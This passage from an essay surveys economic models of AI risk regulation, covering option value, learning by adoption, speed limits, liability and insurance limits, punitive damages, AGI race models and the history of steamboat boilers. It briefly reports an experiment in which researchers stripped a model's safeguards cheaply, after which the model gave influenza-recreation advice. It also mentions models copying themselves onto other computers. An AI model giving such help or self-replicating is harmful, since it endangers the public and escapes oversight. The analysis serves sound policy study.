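The first premise of the discovery argument is that people learn about safety mainly by using a technology. If so, holding back a new AI model would mostly delay the discovery of its faults. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, first for forests and roads and recently for AI.

### The value of keeping a choice open

An irreversible choice has an easily overlooked disadvantage if people expect to know more later, because they won't be able to act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for the development of natural areas, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road next year, after learning more about what the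 forests are worth, but they can't reverse the decision once they build. Planners who compare only the average results of building and not building ignore this difference and will build too often.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short formula for what that person leaves out. Let A be the value of going ahead next year and R the value of refraining, both uncertain today. The option value of waiting is

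E[max(A, R)] − max(E[A], E[R])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what people can expect if they find out A and R before they choose. The second is what they can expect if they learn nothing more and pick whatever looks better on average. The difference is never negative, since people can always ignore what they learn, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher shows that the same formula applies to a company that can put off building a factory until it knows the price of its product.

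A positive option value isn't enough to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher treated it as one cost of acting now, which the benefits may outweigh. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if people can't resolve their ignorance, and that precautions can be irreversible too. Money spent on controlling climate change can't be recovered if the warming turns out to be mild. The chapter also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to people in other countries.

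### A worked example

Suppose a new AI model is worth 10 if it is safe and loses L if it is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × L, or 9.5 − 0.05L.

Waiting a year cuts the gain to 9 but reveals half of the dangerous cases, which the developer then abandons at no loss. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.025L, or 8.55 − 0.025L. Compared with immediate release, it reduces the expected benefit by 0.95 and the expected loss by 0.025L, so waiting is better when L exceeds 38.

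When L is above 190, releasing the model immediately is worse than never releasing it. Waiting is still worthwhile until L reaches 342, so a delay can let people use a technology they would otherwise have to reject.

These results depend on the share r of dangerous cases that the year reveals. Waiting beats immediate release when L exceeds 19/r. If r is a tenth, that threshold is 190, at which point neither choice is worth anything. A year's delay that loses a tenth of the benefits can therefore be the best choice only if it reveals more than a tenth of the dangerous cases.

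Developers may also be able to run a small trial, such as giving the model to 1% of its users for a few weeks. Suppose this cuts the gain only to 9.9 and reveals the same half of the dangerous cases. If harm grows in proportion to scale, a dangerous model causes a loss of only 0.01L during the trial, and the trial is worth 9.405 − 0.02525L. If the model can do all its harm at any scale, the trial is worth 9.405 − 0.05L, because the harm is done before the danger is discovered.

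| Choice | L = 20 | L = 100 | L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8.5 | 4.5 | −5.5 |
| Wait a year | 8.05 | 6.05 | 1.05 |
| Small trial, harm grows with scale | 8.9 | 6.88 | 1.83 |
| Small trial, full harm at any scale | 8.41 | 4.41 | −5.6 |

When L is large enough for waiting to be better than immediate release, a small trial is better than waiting only if harm grows with scale. Even then, the trial is better because it is quick. If it took the whole year, waiting would be slightly better at an L of 100, since the trial would do a little harm and teach us nothing more than waiting would.

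Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. This is good advice for an AI agent that promises customers refunds, because an agent that talks to 1% of the customers will make roughly 1% of the mistakes, but it is poor advice for a model that might copy itself onto other computers, since a single copy could be enough to cause the damage. A trial with a few vetted users carries little risk of misuse because it is unlikely to include anyone who wants to make a virus, but for the same reason it may not reveal that the model would help such a person.

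### Whether the information requires use

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of a project from information that people can get only by starting it. People have to drill a well to be sure that a stretch of seabed holds oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the forest case was more typical of uncertainty about environmental damage. They also asked how much of a project is needed to get the information. If the first well reveals nearly everything, the need for information doesn't justify building the whole oilfield.

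Some of an AI model's risks can be studied once it has been developed, before it is put into use. Evaluators can't test a model's skill with pathogens until someone has trained it, but they can test it before the public gets access. Loss of control is harder to classify. Researchers can learn something from small models, but if only a much more capable model would show the dangerous behaviour, they would have to build that model to study it.

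### If time alone brings the news

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back. The more capable the technology is, the more damage people do when they misuse it.

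In the model, a disaster becomes apparent at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without signs of disaster therefore makes people more confident in the technology, even if nobody is using it. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, but also argue that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption.

The best policy is then to adopt slowly at first and faster later. In the numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and the harm is one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and society discounts the future at 4%. The table shows the formula's results for two rates of improvement in the new technology.

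| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of one | Best share of sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Best share, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes a little over 40 years at the lower growth rate and nearly 60 at the higher one. Faster growth slows adoption for two reasons. Disasters do more harm as the technology becomes more powerful, and when growth is almost as high as the discount rate, most of the benefits lie in the distant future, so a delay of a few decades takes away little of the total. This result holds only if disasters are very harmful. If the harm in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

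At 2.6% growth, the formula implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years, although people grow steadily more confident throughout. Someone who accepts the discovery argument would ask what makes them more confident, and the model's only explanation is that time has passed. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption in a few sectors might help people learn, but leave this for later research.

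They also find that firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the harm. They suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with little potential for harm may use the technology freely and the others have to wait until a set date. To decide which sectors should wait, a regulator would need some idea of how harmful AI could be in each.

### If only adoption brings the news

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) drops the assumption that time alone is enough to reveal whether AI is harmful. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of potential users who adopt it, so nobody learns anything if nobody adopts it. Gans compares this with "lab learning", which doesn't need adoption.

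Suppose, for example, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, also damage of 10. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first, and lab research detects harm half the time. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period for an optimist, who puts the chance of harm at 8%, and a pessimist, who puts it at 11%.

| How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | Optimist (8%) | Pessimist (11%) |
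|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| From adoption | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From adoption | No | 65% | 44% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If people learn from adoption and can reverse it, the limit rises to about 17%, because even a pessimist will accept a probable loss now to find out whether AI is safe. Gans therefore rejects the case for going slowly under these conditions. If people can't reverse adoption, the optimist adopts slightly less and the pessimist tries some AI. Learning from lab research gives nobody a reason to adopt early, and if adoption is also irreversible, both the optimist and the pessimist wait.

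Gans has mostly ordinary harms in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. If the damage in the example were 10,000 instead of 10, learning from reversible adoption would raise the acceptable chance of harm only from 0.01% to about 0.019%. With more periods the acceptable chance would be higher, since a safe technology would keep producing benefits, but it would still be tiny. "Reversible" also means only that people can stop using AI in the next period, which is impossible if ruin comes first. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the article for general readers, concludes that if people can't learn during a pause they should push forward "unless you are really worried". That exception covers the case in dispute, where people fear ruin.

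Gans also considers which harms lab tests can detect. These tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the lab, as medicines and building materials mostly do, but badly when a product's effects depend on how people respond to it. A chatbot might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, and later give them better ways to learn. A short test would miss much of this. These are good reasons to expect most knowledge about everyday AI to come from using it.

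### A firm that knows more than its regulator

These models assume the planner knows as much as anyone about the danger, but a laboratory's engineers usually know more about their AI system than any official does, and the laboratory may not want to share bad news. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) addresses this problem by modelling a firm that learns privately as it scales up a technology. Scale could mean the computing power used in training or the number of users. The firm wants to scale up further than society would like. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, how fast, or whether it can learn anything useful, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result.

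They propose a fixed fee, with no further charge as the firm scales up, and a hard quota. Because the fee is fixed, the firm responds fully to its own discoveries. It is more eager than society to continue, so whenever it decides to stop, society would also want it to stop. The quota guards against what they call weak optimism, where the firm has just enough good news to carry on but society, with the same information, would not.

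Even weak optimism can do a lot of damage if nothing limits a firm's scale. Suppose a firm gains 1 for each unit of scale if its technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful. Society shares these gains and losses, but it also loses 0.01 times the square of the scale if the technology is harmful. A firm that puts the chance of safety at 51% expects a small profit on every unit, so without a quota it keeps growing without limit. Society's expected loss is 47 at a scale of 100 and 4,880 at a scale of 1,000.

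In the worst case, bad news is just likely enough that its absence makes the firm more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for harms that come all at once, such as a pandemic, because every month without harm looks like evidence of safety. But the quota also stops a firm whose evidence is so good that society would want it to continue, since the regulator can't tell that firm from a weakly optimistic one. If the regulator learns too, the best rule is a quota that changes with the regulator's beliefs.

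### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing, which means finding out about a technology by scaling it up, with learning by waiting, which means finding out as time passes while its scale stays the same. Scaling up risks committing society to a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years, so discovering it would take both scale and time.

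In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. In each period, the firm can increase the technology's scale or keep it the same, but never reduce it. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. Its payoff is an increasing convex function of society's, meaning that it bears less than its share of the harm or takes more than its share of the gains. This makes the firm more willing to gamble.

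The regulator can use any taxes, subsidies or caps that depend on the firm's past choices and the regulator's own information. An adaptive speed limit is one of the simplest options. In each period the regulator announces a maximum scale, and the firm pays nothing below it but faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The maximum is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. It rises quickly after good news and stays where it is after bad news.

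Theorem 1 states that no rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, where the worst case covers anything the firm might learn and any gap between its interests and society's that the model allows. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than direct control by the regulator, so no rule can guarantee more than that. Under the speed limit, society does at least that well on average. The firm can depart from the limit only by going slower, and it does so only when its own information makes caution profitable. Society gains even more than the firm from that caution because it has more to lose.

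For example, suppose that society would gain 10 from expanding to the limit if the technology is beneficial and lose 100 if it is harmful, while the firm would gain 10 or lose 20. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 5%, so it expects society to gain 4.5 and permits the expansion. If the firm's private tests put the chance at 40%, the firm expects to lose 2 and holds back, which spares society an expected loss of 34. But if the tests put the chance at 20%, the firm expects to gain 4 and goes ahead, although society's expected loss is 12. The guarantee holds only on average over everything the tests might show, so some bad expansions will still happen.

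Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator will want to keep the rule later. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would do at least as well in every case and better in at least one. If the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. A regulator could match the guarantee at first while also paying firms a bonus for reaching the limit, but it would later want to cancel the bonus, because without it a firm with bad news would stop sooner. Time consistency matters in practice because legislatures can't bind their successors, and a firm that expects the rules to change may scale up or hold back just to influence them.

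Slower growth also gives people time to reduce the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that their results still hold if researchers can find remedies that make a harmful technology beneficial, provided that remedies are no easier to find at a larger scale. The regulator would only need to account for the chance of a remedy when choosing the limit.

The regulator needs to know how much the technology would be worth to society at each scale if it were beneficial, and how much damage it would do if it were harmful. It has to start with the same estimate of the danger as the firm, and understand how its own knowledge will grow with scale and time. It also has to measure the firm's scale and enforce the cap. It doesn't need to know what the firm has learned, or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's.

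A follower of Hayek would object that no authority has most of this knowledge. The value of an AI model at a given scale depends on uses that nobody has found yet. A single measure of scale also treats a million people translating letters the same as a million people looking for weaknesses in software. Since the economic model has only one firm, it leaves out competitors who could notice a use or a fault that the firm missed. Kirzner thought most corrections came from such competitors.

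The guarantee is open to the same objection, because it equals what society would get if the regulator ran the technology alone, which can be very little if the regulator is poorly informed. If the regulator is so pessimistic that it would choose a scale of zero, the cap is zero and nobody learns by using the technology. A rule that does best in the worst case may also do badly in more likely ones, for instance when a firm has excellent evidence of safety but can't convince the regulator.

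Koh and Sanguanmoo have a fair answer to part of this. Below the limit, the firm can act on everything it knows. The limit stops it from doing so only when it wants to go faster, and a firm that doesn't bear all the harm has a reason to go faster even when society would be better off if it didn't. If the firm can show the regulator its evidence, the regulator can raise the limit. This answer is fairly convincing for training a much more capable model, but weak for the many uses of existing models.

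The paper leaves open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. Its discussion of a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models shows how hard the first question is. Koh and Sanguanmoo now think the letter was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from further scaling. A regulator who had capped training in 2023 would have had to raise the cap without most of that evidence, since much of it came from the larger models that the cap would have held back.

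## Harms that prices and liability leave out

In arguing for a speed limit, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that an AI laboratory bears less than its share of the harm it might cause. The discovery argument's third premise, that losses fall largely on the people who make the error, is nearly the opposite. If that premise were true of catastrophic harm from AI, laboratories would slow down on their own when the danger warranted it, and the case for a limit would be much weaker.

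### Errors that cost the firm nothing

Profit and loss can correct an error only if the error changes what a firm pays or receives. If an AI model crashes whenever customers upload long documents, some of them cancel and the laboratory fixes the fault. But the rare user who gets help growing a virus pays the same subscription as everyone else. Blocking that help would take engineers' time and annoy biologists with legitimate questions, so on financial grounds alone the laboratory should not block it.

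Witt, a critic of Hayek, belongs to the evolutionary tradition in economics, which shares Hayek's interest in how markets generate new knowledge. Witt's criticism starts from Hayek's decision to leave technological progress out of the 1968 lecture. Price competition tends toward a balance because firms stop expanding as profits fall. A successful innovation upsets that balance and can spread through the economy before anyone knows its other effects.

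Some people lose money because an innovation makes their skills or machines less valuable. Witt thinks society's gains usually exceed these losses, and that voters insure each other against them through welfare payments because private insurers don't cover them. Damage to health or the environment, however, can far exceed everything the innovators earn, and people often discover it only years later, as they did with the gases that thinned the ozone layer.

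Discovering the harm may not be enough to stop it. In *Innovations, Externalities and the Problem of Economic Progress*, Witt (1996) asked when a society is justified in being so permissive towards innovation, and argued that innovators have only limited incentives to reduce a harm to others even after it is discovered. For example, a laboratory may find that its model helps poisoners and still have no financial reason to act.

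Witt concludes that liberal principles conflict. Innovators should be free to try things, and other people should be free from damage they never agreed to, but nobody can weigh the two in advance if the damage is unknown. He leaves the choice to voters. Unknown harms are a problem for regulators too, because, as Witt writes, "what cannot be predicted cannot be taxed, traded, or prohibited". Wildavsky also assumed that such harms can't be predicted, and he recommended resilience. The argument for precaution is stronger where people can already describe the danger, as with engineered viruses, and the main problem is that the harm would fall on strangers.

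### A $10 trillion harm and a $1 trillion company

Courts can make a firm pay for the harm it does to strangers, but a firm can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they can't pay in full for the harm they cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed the effects of this inability to pay. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000, since either would take everything.

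Even a very large company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a laboratory worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $100 billion. The laboratory can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is only $10 billion.

Suppose also that each $10 billion the laboratory spends on safety halves the risk. The table adds this spending to the expected harm for society and to the expected liability for the laboratory. For simplicity, it ignores that spending on safety leaves less money for victims to claim.

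| Spending on safety | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Total cost to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | $60 billion | $15 billion |
| $20 billion | 0.25% | $45 billion | $22.5 billion |
| $30 billion | 0.125% | $42.5 billion | $31.3 billion |
| $40 billion | 0.063% | $46.3 billion | $40.6 billion |

The laboratory does best by spending nothing, even though spending about $30 billion would be best for society. The first $10 billion would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the laboratory only $5 billion. Shavell proves more generally that when firms are liable for all the harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and richer ones take more care the more they have to lose.

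Judgment-proof firms also take on too many dangerous projects. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

A defender of markets can reply that laboratories don't receive all the benefits of their models either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm without competitors will release an AI system at the right time if the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, equals its customers' gains divided by its own profit. The laboratory in the example pays for a tenth of the expected harm, so the two ratios would match if customers gained $9 for every $1 of profit, which isn't absurd for such a useful technology. This is a good reply about whether to release the model, but not about safety spending. Customers would gain about as much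 from the model if the laboratory also spent $30 billion on making it safer, and the laboratory still wouldn't want to spend the money.

The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell finds that negligence rules work better on judgment-proof firms, because a firm that takes enough care escapes liability. A laboratory worth $5 trillion would spend $20 billion under strict liability, at a total cost of $32.5 billion. If a court would excuse it for spending $30 billion, it would spend that instead. The laboratory worth $1 trillion would still spend nothing, because a $10 billion expected liability is cheaper. The court would also have to know that $30 billion was the right amount, which nobody knows for frontier AI.

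The person who does the damage may have almost no assets. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to strip the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The altered model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. A terrorist who released the virus could never compensate the victims. Shavell suggests extending liability to richer parties who can control the person responsible, but a laboratory that publishes a model's weights gives up control over what anyone does with them.

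The laboratory's expected liability for ruin is zero, because no court would be left to award damages. Its owners would still lose their own lives or freedom, which gives them a strong personal reason to take care. But each owner is only one of about eight billion people at risk, and fear for themselves does not make them take everyone else's losses into account.

### Bargaining and reputation

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can often settle such problems without a regulator if bargaining is cheap enough. In the example above, halving the laboratory's risk costs $10 billion and is worth $50 billion to the people it protects. If the harm would fall equally on everyone in the world, each person should be willing to pay up to $6.25 but would need to pay only $1.25.

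Potential victims won't pay for protection, because anyone who refuses to pay gets the same protection. Collecting $1.25 from each of billions of people would probably cost more than $1.25 per person, and some future victims are not yet born. Witt adds that nobody can bargain over a harm they don't know about. A government could collect the money through taxes, but then the solution would no longer be private.

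Reputation gives laboratories an incentive to be careful without involving the courts, and it can do so before anything goes wrong. If an engineer revealed that a laboratory had skipped its pathogen tests, the laboratory's share price might fall the same day. But this incentive requires outsiders to find out what the laboratory did.

The threat of losing customers has the same ceiling as liability, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. A 1% chance of losing the whole $1 trillion company costs them an expected $10 billion, whether the money goes to victims or disappears because customers leave. If liability would already wipe out the company, losing customers as well adds nothing to the shareholders' loss. A fund that owns a small part of every company is a partial exception, because a $10 trillion disaster would also damage its other investments. Such a fund would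 have good reason to press for more safety, provided it knew enough about a training run to identify what was wrong with it.

### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurance looks more promising. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will want to prevent them, so it may inspect firms and charge careless ones more. It would act much as a regulator might, but with its own money at stake.

Firms whose assets fall furthest short of the damage they could cause have the least reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets insures against $100,000 of damage, and seven-tenths of the premium covers losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Shavell shows that if such a "judgment-proof" firm cares only about its average profit, it will never buy this coverage voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

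Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful a firm is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, it makes matters worse, because a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care when its premium doesn't depend on it. Insurers can easily check whether a factory has installed a safety device, but it is harder to tell how well a company trains its staff. Similarly, an insurer could confirm that a laboratory had tested whether its model gives help with pathogens. It would be harder to judge whether the engineers took the results seriously, though outside audits would help.

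Governments can instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they do anything dangerous. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may keep out firms that should be allowed to operate. An AI start-up might be very careful and still not have $10 billion. Kirzner would object to this rule in particular because it keeps out newcomers.

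Nuclear power shows what happens when a possible accident is too large for insurers. In 1957, private insurers would cover an American reactor for at most $60 million, although a government study had estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Companies were reluctant to build on those terms. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which provided up to $500 million of government cover on top of the private insurance and capped the industry's liability at the total. It later replaced most of the government's share with an industry-funded pool. An operator now buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident anywhere in the country, operators would owe up to about $158 million for every reactor they run. This makes about $16 billion available in total, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any claims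 above that.

Free-market critics call the Act a subsidy, and they are right that a cap on liability weakens the incentive to take care. But even without a cap, a company could not pay more than it owned. Japan sets no limit, yet the owner of the Fukushima plant needed public money to compensate the victims of the 2011 accident. The pool is a more useful precedent for AI than the cap, because it makes every operator pay for the others' accidents and so gives them all a reason to care about the worst-run plant. American reactors have also had government licences and inspectors throughout, so their safety record can't show what liability and insurance would have achieved alone.

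Insurers have become cautious about AI. In late 2025, several large American insurers, including WR Berkley, sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, a data company that drafts standard liability policies for much of the industry, added optional clauses excluding harm from generative AI, which came into use in January 2026. A fault in a popular AI model could affect thousands of an insurer's customers on the same day, making the losses harder to spread across customers than the cost of a fire at one firm.

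AI may still be insurable despite these exclusions, which mostly concern businesses that use AI. Specialist insurers have begun to sell separate cover for AI errors, and a business that loses its cover has more reason to be careful. But if ordinary AI mistakes already make insurers nervous, they are unlikely to choose to cover a $10 trillion catastrophe, a loss roughly ten times the combined capital of all American property and casualty insurers.

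### Making laboratories pay for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has the most developed plan for making liability work despite these limits. Weil's essay in *Noema* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer, which therefore has no financial reason to care whether the toll is one million or ten million. Weil's paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would also have to pay for the disaster it risked.

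Current American law mostly doesn't allow this. Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. Weil would make developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. In February 2026, Harvard College announced a talk in which Weil would also propose compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

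In the earlier example, the laboratory can pay for only $1 trillion of a $10 trillion harm, which leaves $90 billion of expected harm that it will never have to pay for. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a near miss that reveals the danger. Punitive damages of $300 billion, which the laboratory could afford, would then cover the difference, since 30% of $300 billion is $90 billion. If the chance were only 5%, the damages would have to be $1.8 trillion, which is more than the laboratory has. Because its assets are $1 trillion, punitive damages can cover the full $90 billion only if the chance of a near miss is at least 9%.

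Weil accepts that the plan can deter a large disaster only if smaller and more likely incidents of the same kind would come first. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also acknowledged that a laboratory might learn to prevent the small incidents without making the large one less likely. Weil would therefore award high damages only for incidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible, but it requires a court to know how the two risks relate. High damages would also tempt laboratories to conceal near misses, which everyone else needs to learn from.

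Under Weil's proposal for damages, courts would have a real incident to examine, but they would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Anyone who opposes regulation because no authority can know such probabilities should have similar doubts about these damages. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) defends the proposal against van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Those three seem right about disasters that come without near misses.

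When nobody can rely on a court to act after a disaster, the money has to be collected beforehand. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, would require a laboratory to deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying a very powerful system. The laboratory would forfeit the deposit if it deployed the system without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. Tan calls this private liability, but in practice it is a required test backed by a very large fine. Stricter liability for such disasters therefore becomes a precautionary rule.

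### When competitors make each other less safe

So far the laboratory has had no competitors. Kirzner would expect competitors to help, by noticing its errors and winning its customers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a case in which they make things worse. Several firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to be first, and safety makes AGI less likely to cause a disaster that kills or harms everyone, including the firm's competitors.

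If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. A simple example, not taken from the paper, shows one way this can happen. Suppose that only the safety of the first AGI matters, and that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. With two equal firms, one that becomes 10% faster raises its chance from 50% to 52.4%. With ten firms, the same increase raises its chance from 10% to 10.9%, so speed is worth a bit more than a third as much as before. But the firm's safety work now matters in only 10% of cases instead of 50%, so safety is worth only a fifth as much.

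When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing to build AGI even though building it has a negative expected value for the winner. Suppose there are five equal firms and a 60% chance that AGI ends in disaster. Each firm loses 1 in a disaster, and the winner gains 1 if all goes well. The winner's expected value is then 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. A firm that stays in the race has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it can expect 0.4/5 − 0.6, or −0.52. If it leaves and the others carry on as before, it can expect −0.6. Each firm therefore does better by staying, although every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI.

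This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, reports their view that firms may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to cut corners. Critics who accuse Anthropic of protecting its dominance could also be right, since a company can have both motives.

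Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but it doesn't always make AGI more dangerous. Extra resources lower the risk of disaster once AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than a critical number, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed, but raise it if there are more. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few laboratories. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments to go slowly and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. A firm that convincingly commits to safety should even lead its competitors to slow down.

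The result is even bleaker in Tan's model, where two competitors seek a prize that goes entirely to the winner. Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each competitor $10 trillion. By Tan's formulas, each competitor would deploy once the prize reached $111 billion, although society should wait until it reached about $2.3 trillion. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, society's threshold would rise to about $22 trillion, while the competitors' would stay at $111 billion.

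The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect either competitor's decision, because each expects to suffer it anyway if the other deploys. This assumes that the other is about to deploy. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two competitors can agree to hold back before the race begins if they fear a catastrophe more than they want to win. Once the race is under way, Tan's deposit would have to be $20 trillion to remove the problem, which Tan admits is impossible. A deposit of $500 billion would raise the competitors' threshold only from $111 billion to $167 billion. Sharing the prize would also work, but the loser would have to receive about 48% of it.

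Other assumptions make additional competitors look less dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models firms that choose how tightly to restrict their AI systems. Looser restrictions give a firm a better chance of winning, but the least restricted system determines the danger to everyone. As in the unilateralist's curse, one firm decides for all of them, in this case the firm that most wants to win. The others become equally reckless, because being more careful would reduce their own chances without making anyone safer.

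In this model, two competitors are the worst case if winning is worth less to them than a catastrophe would cost. One firm among ten gains much less than one firm among two by being slightly more reckless, but it adds just as much to the danger, so it has more reason to hold back. If winning is worth more than the catastrophe would cost, adding a third competitor increases the danger. Whether society should want more AI laboratories or fewer depends partly on whether the danger comes from the first system to succeed or from the least careful system anyone runs. Regulators would find that hard to determine in advance.

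Competition can also make firms too slow to release AI systems. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms decide whether to release a system now or test it first. If being first brings a large advantage, both may release too early. But if their systems are similar and private tests reveal little, each may wait to learn from the other's release, even when their combined profits would be higher if both went ahead. Wildavsky also describes one person's accident teaching everyone else, but in this model the chance to learn from others gives each firm a reason to wait. The model assumes that firms can withdraw a dangerous system before it does any more harm.

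None of these models has been tested against data on how laboratories divide their budgets, and the most pessimistic ones depend on a very large prize for coming first. They also treat safety mostly as something that slows a firm down, although much of it helps sell the product. A bank will pay more for an AI agent that doesn't approve bad loans, so competing laboratories have a strong reason to look for ways to prevent such mistakes. The bank has no similar reason to pay for protection against an epidemic that its own use of the model would never cause. Competing laboratories will therefore probably discover the kinds of safety that customers want for themselves and neglect those that mostly protect other people.

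## Past technologies in which trial and error was or was not survivable

Steamboat and airliner accidents mostly killed people on board, so the owners had customers who cared about safety. Leaded petrol and the gases that thinned the ozone layer harmed people who had never bought them. The discovery argument assumes that errors give prompt signals people can read, and that society survives each error and can apply the lesson. Differences like these make history a useful test of both premises.

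Four questions help to sort the cases: whether people found out about the harm quickly, whether there was a limit to the damage one mistake could do, whether the loss fell on those who made the mistake, and whether people could abandon the practice and undo its effects.

### Steam boilers

Steamboat disasters killed about 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848, according to an estimate quoted in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). To find out whether the unregulated market was failing, the paper compares the number of boiler explosions on the western rivers with the distance passengers and crew travelled. The table averages its yearly figures.

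| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1833–37 | 2.3 | 22 |
| 1839–43 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1848–52 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 3 |

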